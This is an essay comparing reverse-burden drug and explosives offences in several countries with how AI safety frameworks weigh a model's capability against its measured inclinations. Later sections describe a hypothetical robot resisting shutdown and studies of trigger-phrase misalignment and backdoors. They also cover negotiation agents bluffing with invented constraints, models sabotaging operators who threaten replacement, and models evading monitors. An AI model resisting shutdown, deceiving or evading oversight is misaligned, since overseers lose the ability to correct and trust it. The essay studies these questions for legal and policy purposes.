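With a permitted inference, the prosecution must still prove both possession and purpose. If the law presumes purpose until the defendant raises a doubt, the presumption removes the purpose element only when he has nothing to put forward. With a reverse burden, purpose remains part of the offense, but jurors must convict a defendant who they think may well have lacked it.

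### *Leary* and the more-likely-than-not test

In 1965 Timothy Leary, a psychologist famous for promoting psychedelic drugs, drove from New York to Laredo, Texas, with marijuana. He crossed the bridge to the Mexican customs station and came back. One of the federal charges against him required proof that someone had smuggled the marijuana into the country and that he knew it. Congress had made possession "sufficient evidence to authorize conviction", unless the accused explained the possession to the jury's satisfaction. Leary testified that he did not know where his marijuana had been grown.

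In *Leary v. United States* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a criminal presumption is unconstitutional unless a court can say "with substantial assurance" that the presumed fact is more likely than not to follow from the proved one. Federal authorities had made some 79% of their marijuana seizures between 1962 and 1967 at ports and borders, so the Court accepted that most marijuana smoked in the United States came from abroad. But it did not follow that most people who had marijuana knew this.

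The justices went through five ways in which a smoker could have found out:

- knowing the national figures and drawing the conclusion;
- smuggling the drug personally;
- hearing indirectly where local supplies came from;
- asking for foreign marijuana, or being told by the seller that it was foreign;
- recognizing it by its look, packaging or taste.

The Court could not find that a majority of possessors had learned the source in any of these ways. The best evidence would have been what smokers believed about the source. Many smokers had testified to Congress before it passed the law, but nobody had asked them about this. The Court therefore struck down the presumption of knowledge.

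Two arguments for presumptions failed in *Leary*. The government argued that a smoker knows better than anyone where he got his drugs, so it is fair to make him explain. The Court relied on its earlier ruling that this convenience counts only if the inference is sound. It also declined to consider whether Congress could have banned possession outright, because Congress had not done so and the Court had to judge the crime as defined. Singapore's courts have accepted versions of both arguments.

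The ruling showed how heavily prosecutors had relied on such presumptions. In *United States v. Liguori* (1971), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld orders that threw out older convictions of four men. Police had arrested two of them after they agreed to sell 48 pounds of marijuana to a federal agent. Prosecutors had offered no evidence at any of the trials that the drugs were smuggled or that the accused knew it. Applying *Leary*'s test in *Turner*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the inference of smuggling for heroin but not for cocaine.

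The "more likely than not" test in *Leary* is a low standard for a criminal case. If 60 of every 100 people caught with a certain amount of a drug are dealers, a presumption that anyone with that amount is a dealer passes the test, although it is wrong about the other 40. *Leary* did not decide whether a presumption must also meet the standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Ten years later, in *County Court of Ulster County v. Allen*, the Court said that the *Leary* test is enough if jurors are free to reject the inference and it is not the only basis for the verdict.

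### Quantity as evidence in Virginia

A Virginia statute on possession with intent to distribute once provided that a conviction "may be based solely upon evidence as to the quantity" of the drug. In *Sharp v. Commonwealth* (1972), the Supreme Court of Virginia struck down that provision as unconstitutional but left the offense in place. The court explained how prosecutors could still use evidence of quantity in *Hunter v. Commonwealth* (1973).

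Police raided an apartment in Newport News where Edgar Hunter was a guest. They saw him throw down a paper containing a syringe and needle, then drop a cold-medicine bottle holding 71 capsules of heroin. A judge sitting without a jury convicted him of possession with intent to distribute and sentenced him to four years in prison. Hunter argued that he was an unlucky guest who had got the bottle just before the police knocked.

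The Supreme Court of Virginia upheld the conviction. It reasoned that the owner of 71 capsules does not let the bottle pass around a room like a pack of cigarettes. The heroin was packed ready to distribute, it was the only supply in the apartment, and somebody else there had recently injected some. Nothing in the record showed whether Hunter used heroin himself, although the syringe he threw away might suggest that he did.

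The court added that a quantity greater than users ordinarily keep for themselves may be enough on its own to prove intent. This can be reconciled with *Sharp*, because the statute struck down there named no amount and so covered one capsule as well as a thousand. Under *Hunter*, someone has to decide in each case whether the quantity is more than a user would normally have. The legislature cannot make possession sufficient proof of intent regardless of the amount.

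### *Oakes* and small amounts

Police found David Oakes with eight one-gram vials of hashish oil and, at the station, $619.45. He told them he had bought ten vials for $150 for his own use and that the money came from a workers' compensation check. Prosecutors charged him with possession for the purpose of trafficking.

Section 8 of Canada's Narcotic Control Act divided trials for possession for the purpose of trafficking into two stages. The court first decided whether the accused possessed the drug. If he did, he had an opportunity to establish that he was not holding it for trafficking. If he failed, the court had to convict him of the graver offense, which raised the maximum sentence from seven years to life. The section applied to any quantity. Some courts had read it to require only that the accused produce some evidence, but the Supreme Court of Canada held that "establish" means prove,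 so section 8 imposed a full reverse burden.

The Court held that this violated the presumption of innocence in the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, because a judge could have a reasonable doubt about trafficking and still have to convict. The violation remained even though the accused had to meet a lower standard of proof than the prosecution. Nor was it enough that possession made trafficking more likely, since one fact may rationally tend to prove another without proving it beyond reasonable doubt. In this respect the Canadian ruling is stricter than *Leary*.

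Under section 1 of the Charter, a government can still justify a reasonable limit on a right by showing that the law has an important aim, that its means are rationally connected to that aim, that it restricts the right as little as possible, and that its harm is proportionate. The Supreme Court of Canada readily accepted that reducing drug trafficking is important enough. But it found no rational connection between possession and the presumed purpose of trafficking, because having "a small or negligible quantity" of a drug does not suggest trafficking. Five of the seven judges joined this reasoning, and the other two reached the same result by adopting Justice Martin's opinion in the court below.

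Small amounts mattered because the presumption covered them too. It would be rational to infer that a man with a suitcase full of heroin intended to traffic it. Peter Hogg, a leading writer on Canada's constitution, therefore argued that section 8 should have failed at the next step, for restricting the right more than necessary. Mathen's *Rational Connections*, written for the ruling's 25th anniversary, defends the Court's approach. On her reading, a law is irrational if it predictably risks convicting people who have not committed the offense it defines.

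Mathen also shows that Canadian judges later relaxed the requirement. In *R v Chaulk* (1990) they upheld a rule that makes an accused person prove insanity, because disproving it would be a "nearly impossible task" for prosecutors, even though the rule allows the conviction of someone who may well have been insane. In *R v Downey* (1992) they upheld, by four votes to three, a rule presuming that anyone who lived with prostitutes or was habitually in their company was living on their earnings, unless there was evidence to the contrary.

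The Supreme Court of Canada upheld a law on burglars' tools for a different reason in *R. v. Holmes* (1988). The law required the accused to prove a lawful excuse, but it applied only if the circumstances supported a reasonable inference that the tool was for housebreaking. The court held that this was not a reverse burden, because prosecutors still had to produce circumstantial evidence of the purpose before the accused had to respond.

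Justice Martin observed in *Oakes* that when the amount does indicate trafficking, a jury's common sense will usually lead it to that conclusion without a presumption. The same reasoning applies to all these rules, so a presumption mostly changes the verdict in cases where the ordinary evidence would have left jurors unsure.

### Singapore's presumption of trafficking

Section 17 of Singapore's Misuse of Drugs Act 1973 avoids one fault of the Canadian law because it applies only above set quantities. The law presumes that anyone caught with more than 2 grams of diamorphine, the active drug in heroin, is trafficking (Malay Mail, 2025). The threshold is 15 grams for cannabis and 25 grams for methamphetamine. Above these amounts, the accused must prove on the balance of probabilities that they had the drug for some other purpose.

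The presumption can have far more severe consequences in Singapore than in the Canadian case. Simple possession carries at most ten years in prison for a first offender. Trafficking in the most dangerous drugs carries at least five years in prison and caning, and above 15 grams of diamorphine the penalty is death, with limited exceptions for couriers. In *Muhammed Izwan Bin Borhan v Public Prosecutor* (2025), one issue was whether the accused had rebutted the presumption of trafficking. The Court of Appeal upheld mandatory death sentences for two men in the case, which involved 26.19 grams of diamorphine and 252.04 grams of methamphetamine.

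Under section 18 of the Act, a person who has the keys to a place where police find drugs is presumed to possess the drugs, and a person who possesses a drug, or is presumed to, is presumed to know what it is. Prosecutors can use these two presumptions together, but Singapore's judges do not let them add the section 17 presumption of trafficking in the same case. To rely on section 17, prosecutors must prove possession and knowledge without the section 18 presumptions.

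On 28 August 2025, in *Jumaat bin Mohamed Sayed and others v Attorney-General*, the Singapore Court of Appeal rejected a challenge to the section 18 presumptions by four prisoners sentenced to death. The prisoners had pointed out that if the two sides' accounts were equally convincing, the accused would lose, even though nobody had shown that he was probably guilty. If the presumptions were to stand, they asked the court to read the law as requiring the accused only to raise a reasonable doubt.

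The judges relied mainly on *Ong Ah Chuan v Public Prosecutor*, a 1980 Privy Council decision on the presumption of trafficking. The Privy Council, in London, was then Singapore's final court of appeal. Lord Diplock reasoned that the constitution requires only "material before the court that is logically probative" of the offense. He said the threshold quantities were many times a typical addict's daily dose, so someone moving that much was probably trafficking, and that the accused knows his own purpose best. He added that because possessing the drug was already a crime, the accused could have no "wholly innocent explanation" for it.

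These arguments closely resemble the two that failed in *Leary*. Lord Diplock went further, saying he would see no constitutional objection to a presumption based on any measurable quantity. He cited Canada's Narcotic Control Act as an example, six years before the Supreme Court of Canada struck down its presumption in *Oakes*.

Marcus Teo, a lawyer for the prisoners, objected that knowing a fact does not make it easy to prove. A user who lives alone may have no witness to his habit and no record of his purchases. The Singapore Court of Appeal agreed, but answered that the accused is still better placed than the prosecution to explain himself. That supports requiring the accused to give his explanation first, but it is a weaker reason for convicting him when the explanation is as likely to be true as false. Requiring him only to raise a doubt would avoid such convictions.

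The judges also said that the prosecution's overall burden never shifts, because it must always prove the facts that trigger a presumption. That describes the procedure correctly, but a user with three grams of diamorphine who cannot prove his habit receives the same verdict as if the burden had shifted. The two men in *Ong Ah Chuan* had 100 and 600 times the minimum, so they would probably have been convicted on Lord Diplock's common-sense inference without any presumption, but that inference is much less persuasive for amounts just above the threshold.

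The Singapore Court of Appeal stressed that it was deciding only whether the presumptions were constitutional, and that Parliament must decide whether to keep them. The government had already said in April 2025 that it had no plans to amend the Act.

### Where to set the quantity

New South Wales, Australia, has a similar rule known as deemed supply. Section 29 of its Drug Misuse and Trafficking Act 1985 presumes that a person who has at least the "trafficable quantity" of a drug has it for supply, unless he proves otherwise. This raises the maximum prison sentence from two years for possession to 15 years for supply of most drugs. The trafficable quantity is 3 grams for heroin, cocaine and methamphetamine, and 0.75 grams for MDMA, the drug in ecstasy. Because the law counts the weight of the whole pill, three ordinary ecstasy pills can be enough.

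A threshold rests on the assumption that few drug users would have that much for themselves. Caitlin Hughes, Alison Ritter, Nicholas Cowdery (a former chief prosecutor of New South Wales) and Benjamin Phillips tested this assumption in a 2014 study for the Australian Institute of Criminology. They compared the amounts regular users reported consuming and buying in national surveys with the legal thresholds across Australia. They found that some users risked exceeding a threshold with drugs meant only for themselves. The risk was greatest for people who used MDMA and people who lived in New South Wales or South Australia.

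The study measured which users the thresholds could catch, not how many users courts have wrongly convicted. Some would have persuaded a court that the drugs were for their own use, and police or prosecutors would have let others plead guilty to possession. Surveys of regular users also provide little evidence about occasional users, who probably hold less. But the finding is serious for a rule that shifts the burden of proof, because such a rule most affects people whose amounts are consistent with personal use.

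Britain considered a milder version. Section 2 of the Drugs Act 2005 would have required jurors to assume that an accused person with at least a prescribed amount intended to supply it, unless there was enough evidence to raise a doubt about that intention. The government consulted on the amounts but decided not to bring the section into force. British prosecutors still have to prove an intention to supply from the circumstances.

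Any single threshold quantity is hard to defend, because a low one catches users who buy in bulk and a high one lets dealers avoid the presumption by carrying just under it. Legislators also have to revise the threshold as drugs become stronger or buying habits change. A capability threshold for AI has to be revised in the same way if it is used in place of evidence of how a model is inclined to behave.

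### Proving a lawful purpose

The reverse burden in the Explosive Substances Act 1883 requires more of the accused than any drug law described here. Parliament passed the Act in a hurry amid fear of Irish nationalist bombings. Under section 4(1), prosecutors must prove that a person knowingly had an explosive in circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion that he did not have it for a "lawful object". He is then guilty unless he shows that he had it for a lawful object. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

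In a Northern Irish case, *R v Fegan*, Lord MacDermott called the section a compromise between an offense that requires proof of an unlawful purpose and an outright ban. Parliament softened the section by letting the accused and his or her spouse give evidence, which the ordinary law did not then allow. The accused must show a lawful purpose, so a person who kept an explosive for no particular reason is guilty, though he would not be guilty of an ordinary possession-with-intent offense.

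Chez Copeland lived with his mother in a terraced house in Coventry, England. In April 2018 police found that he had made about ten grams or less of a sensitive high explosive in the garden shed. He had set off or tried to set off other homemade explosives in the back garden on six or seven occasions and filmed them. He said he had become interested in bomb disposal after watching the film *The Hurt Locker*. He had been diagnosed with autism as a child and described his interest in explosives as obsessive.

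Before the trial, the judge ruled that experimentation and self-education could not be a lawful object, so Copeland could not put that defense to the jury. The Court of Appeal agreed, and both courts relied on *R v Riding* (2009), in which a man said he had built a pipe bomb to see whether he could. The UK Supreme Court reversed the ruling by three votes to two in *R v Copeland* (2020) and held that Copeland could present the defense.

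Lord Sales, for the majority, reasoned that "object" is an ordinary word for a purpose, and that in England a purpose is lawful unless a law forbids it. People have long experimented privately with chemicals, and an 1875 Act had allowed them to make small amounts of gunpowder for experiments. The accused does not need a precise plan. *Fegan* had accepted self-defense as a lawful object for a man who kept a pistol because of threats, although nobody could know in advance whether he would ever use it lawfully. Lord Sales distinguished *Riding* on its facts, because the defendant there could have tested his skill by filling the pipe with sand.

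The dissenting judges, Lord Lloyd-Jones and Lord Hamblen, thought the accused must say how he will use the explosive, in enough detail to show that the use may be lawful. They argued that "private education" does not describe any use, and that "personal experimentation" describes one only vaguely and gives no reason for it. Because explosions in a back garden obviously endanger other people and their property, they thought Copeland needed to say how he would avoid that risk. They saw self-defense as different because the law already limits when and how a person may use force.

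The disagreement matters because the fairness of a reverse burden depends on the range of explanations a court will consider. Once there is reasonable suspicion, a narrow reading of "lawful object" would bring section 4(1) close to banning private hobbyists from having explosives, whatever they planned. The majority avoided that result while still taking account of the danger to neighbors. If the accused knew that his experiments would injure someone, or was reckless about that risk, his purpose would no longer be wholly lawful and the defense would fail. But jurors would decide that after hearing the evidence, and Copeland would still have to persuade them that his account was probably true.

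## What corresponds to criminal purpose in an AI system

In every possession-with-intent offense, the accused has both the thing and the purpose, even when he means somebody else to use it. Chez Copeland, for example, made his explosive, kept it in his mother's shed and was the only person who could explain what it was for. An AI system usually involves a developer who trains the model, a user who gives it tasks, and the model itself, which sometimes behaves in ways that neither of them wanted. A harmful purpose, or something like one, can come from any of the three.

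### Developer, user and model

The developer's purpose matters most when someone builds a model to do harm. With the abuse-image generators that section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 bans, the harmful purpose is that of whoever trained the model, even if the person who now holds a copy has no plan to use it. Before the Bill reached Parliament, PoliticsHome's *Crime And Policing Bill Expected To Criminalise AI Models* reported that ministers were considering an offense for technology firms that enable the creation of such images. The offense Parliament passed is narrower and should not affect firms merely because someone could misuse their general models. Many developers are companies, whose purposes are those of the people who run them. Under the Act, a director or manager who consents to or connives at a company's section 72 offense also commits it.

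Few developers want their models to cause harm, so a rule based only on developers' purposes would rarely apply. More often the user has the harmful purpose. A man might ask a general chatbot to help him break into his former employer's network. The developer built the chatbot to help programmers, and the model can find weaknesses but has no tendency to attack anyone unasked. Criminal law can deal with this man much as it deals with a burglar and his crowbar. Cases without such a user are harder. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) finds that in its other scenarios somebody would be liable in 10 of 20 outcomes, provided that the person had the required knowledge, intent or negligence.

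A developer who offers a model to the public cannot investigate each user's purpose, but can predict that some purposes will be harmful. If one user in a million wanted to attack a hospital's network, a model with 100 million users would have 100 such users. Whoever sets a capability threshold for misuse can therefore leave purpose out and assume that, once a model could give an attacker serious help, some user will intend harm.

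In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) reason similarly about defamation. They would hold designers responsible for foreseeable misuse, because a reasonable designer knows that some people will use a chatbot to defame others. This is stricter than the usual view of a shop that sells a kitchen knife to someone who later stabs a neighbor. One difference is scale. Another is that the shop loses control of the knife once it is sold, whereas a developer who runs a model on its own computers can still refuse requests and watch for abuse. A developer who publishes the model for anyone to download gives up that control, and so has to take precautions before release.

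Sometimes neither the developer nor the user wants the harm. In 2015 an art project gave a program called Random Darknet Shopper $100 in bitcoin each week to buy things from an online marketplace, and it bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Swiss police seized the program and its purchases, but later returned everything except the Ecstasy. The prosecutor accepted that possessing the drug had been a reasonable way to start a public debate, so the artists' purpose counted in their favor. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) describes a hypothetical program that buys necessities for college dormitories and learns from its users that "necessities" can mean more than its developers had in mind. It buys Ecstasy, which its developers could not reasonably have foreseen, so only the tendency it learned explains the purchase.

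| Example | Developer | User | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse-image generator | Wants it to produce abuse images | May have no plan to use it | Produces them when asked |
| Chatbot used for a break-in | Wants to help programmers | Wants to break into a network | Has the skill, but no tendency to attack unasked |
| Dormitory shopping program | Wants it to buy necessities | Wants necessities | Tends to buy an illegal drug |

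### Definitions of intent for machines

The shopping program's tendency would match a criminal purpose more closely if the program could intend something. In 2022 Hal Ashton proposed definitions of intent for software that draw on English and American criminal law. Under the main definition, a system directly intends a result if all of the following are true:

- it could have acted differently;
- it can observe the result or infer it;
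- by its own estimate, its action could bring the result about;
- the result is its aim.

The last condition is the hardest to check in a machine. Ashton suggests asking whether the system would have acted differently if its action could not have produced the result.

One of Ashton's examples is a program that recommends videos. Its developers trained it to maximize viewing time, and it has learned that distressing videos can keep people watching longer. If people keep watching only because they are upset, the program intends their distress as a means to its aim. If the distress is an almost certain by-product, the program intends it "obliquely". English murder law allows jurors to find intention in the second case under *Woollin*, while the Model Penal Code would classify it as knowledge.

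Ashton's definition of ulterior intent comes closest to the purpose element because it concerns future acts. A system has ulterior intent if it can foresee a situation in which it would intend the result and is already committed to acting that way if the situation arises. If the recommender tries to keep people hooked only after they click on certain videos, it has the intent before anyone clicks, as long as its programming stays the same. Ashton infers that releasing a system with an ulterior intent to commit a crime would already be an attempt in English law. That seems too strong, since *Geddes* shows that an attempt requires more than preparation, but the description would fit a possession-with-intent offense.

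Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intent by comparing what an agent did with what it could have done instead. An agent intends an outcome if, once that outcome was guaranteed anyway, some other action would be at least as good for the agent. In symbols, an agent with plan *π* intends outcome *O* if there is an alternative plan *π′* for which

E[U | *π*] ≤ E[U | *π′*, with *O* guaranteed]

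Here U is the agent's score and E is its average value. The full definition also requires that the guarantee include nothing unnecessary, which excludes side effects.

One of their examples is a robot that fetches coffee and resists when somebody tries to switch it off. Suppose delivering the coffee earns 10 points and resisting loses 1. The robot scores 9 if it resists and 0 if it doesn't, because it is switched off before it can deliver the coffee. If it were guaranteed to stay on, it would score 10 without resisting, which is better than 9. It therefore intends to stay on, although nobody gave it that goal. Now suppose resisting also startles the person at the switch. If the person were guaranteed to be startled, a robot that didn't resist would still be switched off and score 0, so the robot does not intend to startle anyone. For the same reason, this definition would not count the distress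 the recommender causes as a by-product as intended, which makes it closer in that respect to the Model Penal Code than to *Woollin*.

Nobody can read a language model's score in this way, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioral test. The tester guarantees an outcome and watches whether the system changes what it does. They told GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to make the user say "banana". GPT-4 stopped hinting when the user had already said "banana" but continued when the user said "apple", so by this test it intended the user to say "banana" and not "apple".

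When asked to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, GPT-4 complied, but it refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named C-4, or that the mention of C-4 may have changed how it balanced being helpful against avoiding harm. They also say it is unclear how far language models fit their definition, which assumes an agent that reliably adapts its behavior to its goals.

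Even a clear result would establish less than a possession offense requires. GPT-4 aimed at "banana" because a prompt told it to and had no such aim before the conversation began, whereas the man with the knife in his drawer has a plan that persists while he is asleep or at work.

### Managing without the machine's intent

Ayres and Balkin think that looking for intentions in current AI programs is a mistake. If liability depended on intentions, people could escape responsibility by having a program do what a human employee could not lawfully do. They would use two familiar legal methods instead. One is to presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The other is to require the people who design, train and use it to take reasonable care, whatever anyone intended. On this view, the question about the dormitory shopping program is whether its developers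 took reasonable steps to stop it from buying illegal goods.

They also explain why the law usually considers what a person was thinking. Objective standards can frighten people out of innocent or valuable conduct, especially speech, so courts look at a person's actual state of mind mainly to protect that person's liberty. Today's programs have no such liberty and cannot be frightened out of speaking.

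This is a good reason not to give models the protections of a criminal defendant. But the purpose element also keeps a law from covering harmless conduct, such as buying bleach to clean a bathroom. A rule that restricted every capable model would burden the people who use those models for good ends. Under an objective standard, evidence of inclination could help limit that burden, because it bears on how much risk a developer is taking. A developer who knows that a model often deletes files it was told to keep has to take more precautions than one whose model almost never does this.

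Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, take a position between these views. They argue that intent in law is a tool for allocating responsibility, and that judges already attribute it to companies, which have no minds. They would treat a system's conduct as intentional for some legal purposes after considering five factors:

- how independently the system acts;
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles;
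- whether its design leads people to rely on it;
- how hard its behavior is to explain;
- where people use it.

To test persistence, researchers asked an AI agent to build a web server and deliberately caused failures along the way, such as missing software and blocked permissions. In 50 trials, the agent often changed its methods and sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. This is evidence of purposeful behavior, but the purpose came from its instructions. A second experiment, more relevant to inclination, simulated 100 negotiations over a software license. Agents invented budget limits and cost constraints to get better terms, although nobody had told them to bluff.

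Gervais and Nay would not convict an AI system of a crime, because nobody can deter or shame it. They would ask whether the people who release it were reckless. A court may treat a developer who deliberately avoids testing as if they knew what the tests would have shown. Otherwise, a developer could avoid any rule based on a system's inclination by not testing for it.

### Inclination is closer to a disposition

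A measured inclination differs from an intention as defined by Ashton or by Ward and colleagues. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, describe propensities as "systematic tendencies of a model to produce particular behaviours". Researchers usually report them as a rate across many test situations. If a model sends confidential files to outsiders in 12 of 1,000 test runs, its rate is 1.2%. The model might have had something like an aim in some of those runs and misunderstood which files were confidential in others, but the rate counts them all equally. The rate also depends on which situations the testers chose.

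Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give an example of a tendency that affects behavior without being a plan. A model has to choose the pot with more money, but it slightly prefers red. It may take $100 in a red pot over $101 in a blue one, but not over $200. In the first case, it loses a dollar without aiming to lose money. The temper of a man who lashes out when drunk works the same way.

In *Robinson v. California*, Justice Harlan thought a state could not punish a "propensity" on its own. A rule that punished a model for its inclination would be open to the same objection. The model did not choose its training and cannot decide to drop a tendency. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points out that punishing a whole model for one agent's act would also affect "innocent" instances, the other copies of it at work elsewhere. Abbott and Sarch think a coherent case for punishing AI is possible, partly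 because punishment could deter the people behind it and express condemnation. They still reject punishing AI because it would require radical legal changes and could lead to pressure to give AI systems rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law for people, perhaps with wider civil liability.

The objection is much weaker if the response is a safeguard. Courts and legislators already act on dispositions when they want to prevent harm without blaming anyone. Justice Stewart accepted in *Robinson* that a state might order treatment for addiction. Gervais and Nay mention the rule that makes an animal's keeper liable for its "known dangerous propensities". An owner who knows that his dog bites has to keep it behind a fence or pay for the injuries, and nobody has to decide whether the dog meant to hurt anyone.

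Developers can also do more about a model's tendencies than an owner can about a dog's. They can retrain the model, limit its access to tools, have people check its work or delay its release, so safeguards do not depend on the model's ability to reform itself. Testers can even shift a model's inclination with a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's request. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) uses such prompts to move models along scales from −3 to +3.

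The same measure can be a punishment or a safeguard, depending on the reason for it. Switching a model off because it deserves to suffer for what it did would be a punishment, and would make little sense. Switching it off until engineers have fixed a dangerous tendency is a safeguard, justified only while the danger lasts. Safeguards burden developers and users, so a regulator needs reasonable evidence before imposing them. If a law made it a crime for a developer to ignore a required safeguard, the usual principles of fault would apply to the developer.

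### When the inclination depends on a condition

A low overall rate of misaligned answers can hide a high rate in particular circumstances. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI models on mixtures of harmless and harmful examples. In one mixture, 20% of the examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of general questions. When the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

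In another experiment, the training data mixed code containing security flaws with ordinary helpful conversations. When 20% of the data was flawed code, the GPT-4o model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 22.3% of the time when a system prompt told it to put its answers in a code template. Further training on 10,000 harmless examples did not reliably remove the problem in models first trained on the flawed code.

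The criminal rule on conditional intent is a useful guide to these cases. A model's tendency to sabotage its operators' work only when they threaten to replace it should count as a harmful inclination, like the carjacker's plan to shoot only a driver who resists. The operators are entitled to replace the model, just as the driver is entitled to keep his car, so the threat does not excuse the sabotage. A tendency to write flawed code only after a secret trigger phrase should count too. But a tendency to attack computer networks only when their owners have authorized a security test should not count, because the owners' consent removes the harm, as it does in the Model Penal Code's exception.

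The parallel extends to which conditions should count, but it does not make an inclination an intention. The carjacker has already decided what to do if the driver resists, whereas the model with the fish recipes may have no aim until somebody mentions fishing, and perhaps not even then. An attacker who deliberately trained a trigger phrase into a model has an ordinary criminal purpose, whether or not the model has one.

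Katyal criticizes conditional purpose because some conditions are very unlikely to arise. That criticism applies more strongly to choosing safeguards than to judging guilt. If one conversation in 1,000 contained a cue that produced misaligned answers 8.7% of the time, the overall rate would be about one in 11,500. Regulators might reasonably accept that rate for rude answers but not for help with a biological weapon. A trigger phrase's rarity in ordinary conversations offers little protection, because someone who discovers it can use it as often as he likes. Developers regularly retire old models, so a tendency that appears only under threat of replacement would matter for almost any model that has it.

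## AI rules that combine capability with inclination

Most safety rules that AI companies write for themselves depend on what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, identifies nine features that many company policies share. These include capability thresholds and a promise to draw out a model's full abilities in testing, but no test of its inclinations.

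Several newer AI rules take inclination into account, but none is structured quite like a possession-with-intent offense. One of Google's rules requires safeguards based on a model's capability alone, but the company can skip some of them if the model's inclination is harmless. Other rules treat inclination as one piece of evidence about risk, and a few respond directly to harmful behavior.

Suppose a company has two models equally good at hiding their actions from the people who monitor them. The candid model almost never hides its actions, while the evasive model does so whenever it helps finish a task. AI rules differ in whether, and how much, they treat the two differently.

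### Capability alone

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. To set them, Google identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the smallest set of abilities that would make each one possible.

The levels for misuse cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. A model reaches the cyber level if it gives attackers enough "uplift" in high-impact attacks to add to the severe harm they are likely to cause. Uplift means help beyond what attackers would have without generative AI. The harmful purpose belongs to the user, so the candid model and the evasive model reach the level at the same point.

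Once a model has reached a misuse level, Google has to judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing it outside the company. The judgment depends on how well the safeguards work, how wide the release is, whether other public models can already do the same, and how often people have attempted this kind of misuse. The model's tendencies matter only indirectly. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a safeguard, and Google may test how often the model refuses. A tendency to refuse therefore counts as a barrier to misuse rather than as evidence of intent.

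Under Google's framework, a model that reaches none of the levels poses an acceptable risk regardless of how it tends to behave, even if it is evasive. Similarly, a man with a violent temper but no knife commits no possession offense.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European requirements, takes the same approach even to the risk that people lose control of a model. Its three tiers for loss of control depend on how independently a model can work and how well it can deceive. A model in the middle tier does complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection. For example, it might exploit gaps in a monitoring system "if incentivized to do so". Under that wording, the incentive can come from the tester. The candid model would therefore be in the same tier as the evasive one, because it could evade its monitors if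 somebody gave it a reason to.

OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. It also leans toward caution when test results are unclear, and has treated models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. The thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy on severe risks, also concern capabilities. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The classification did not depend on whether Astra would do this unasked.

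### Lack of inclination as an excuse

The rule closest to a two-part test is the lower of Google's levels for misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Google calls it the Stealth and Situational Awareness level. Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to find and use relevant details of the setting where the model is running. A model reaches the level when it has enough of both that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without further safeguards.

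Both models reach this level, since it depends only on ability. But Google can satisfy the rule for deploying such a model in two ways. It can add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning or restricting its access to tools, until the remaining risk is acceptable. Or it can conclude that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" needed to create a material risk of significant harm. The candid model might qualify the second way, while the evasive model would need the safeguards.

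Even with the excuse, Google must keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, adequately secure. A thief could retrain a stolen copy, which would make evidence that the original was candid worthless. Google must also reassess the misalignment risk periodically after a model has reached the level. The rule covers outside releases and high-risk uses inside Google, such as automating AI research, but not further development, so Google could continue training the evasive model without either the safeguards or the excuse.

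In law, this rule most closely resembles a reverse burden, like the one Chez Copeland faced once his explosives had aroused suspicion. Under Google's rule, a model's capability is grounds for suspicion, and evidence about its inclination can rebut it. The rule's standard, "very unlikely", is more demanding than the balance of probabilities that English and Singaporean defendants have to meet. But unlike Copeland, who had to persuade a jury, Google assesses its own model.

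The excuse applies only at a level that Google associates with "significant but not severe" harm. Google added such lower levels, called Tracked Capability Levels, in April 2026. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes earlier versions of the framework as taking an exploratory approach to models that start to think deceptively. Version 3.1 turned this approach into a defined level with its own conditions for going ahead.

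### Inclination as one factor among several

Google does not allow the excuse at the higher levels for misalignment. These levels concern a model's ability to do AI research, which could make AI progress faster than people can manage. A model reaches one of them if Google has used it to speed up AI progress substantially over the historical rate. It reaches the other if it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

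For a model at either level, Google judges the remaining risk using "information pertaining to model propensities", the effectiveness of its safeguards, and the severity of past incidents. If the evidence suggests that misalignment is unlikely, the safeguards need not be as strong. The candid model would get lighter safeguards than the evasive one, but a good record alone would not exempt it from them. Google must also have a safety case, a reasoned argument that it has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. The stricter treatment is appropriate because misjudging a model's inclination would do more harm.

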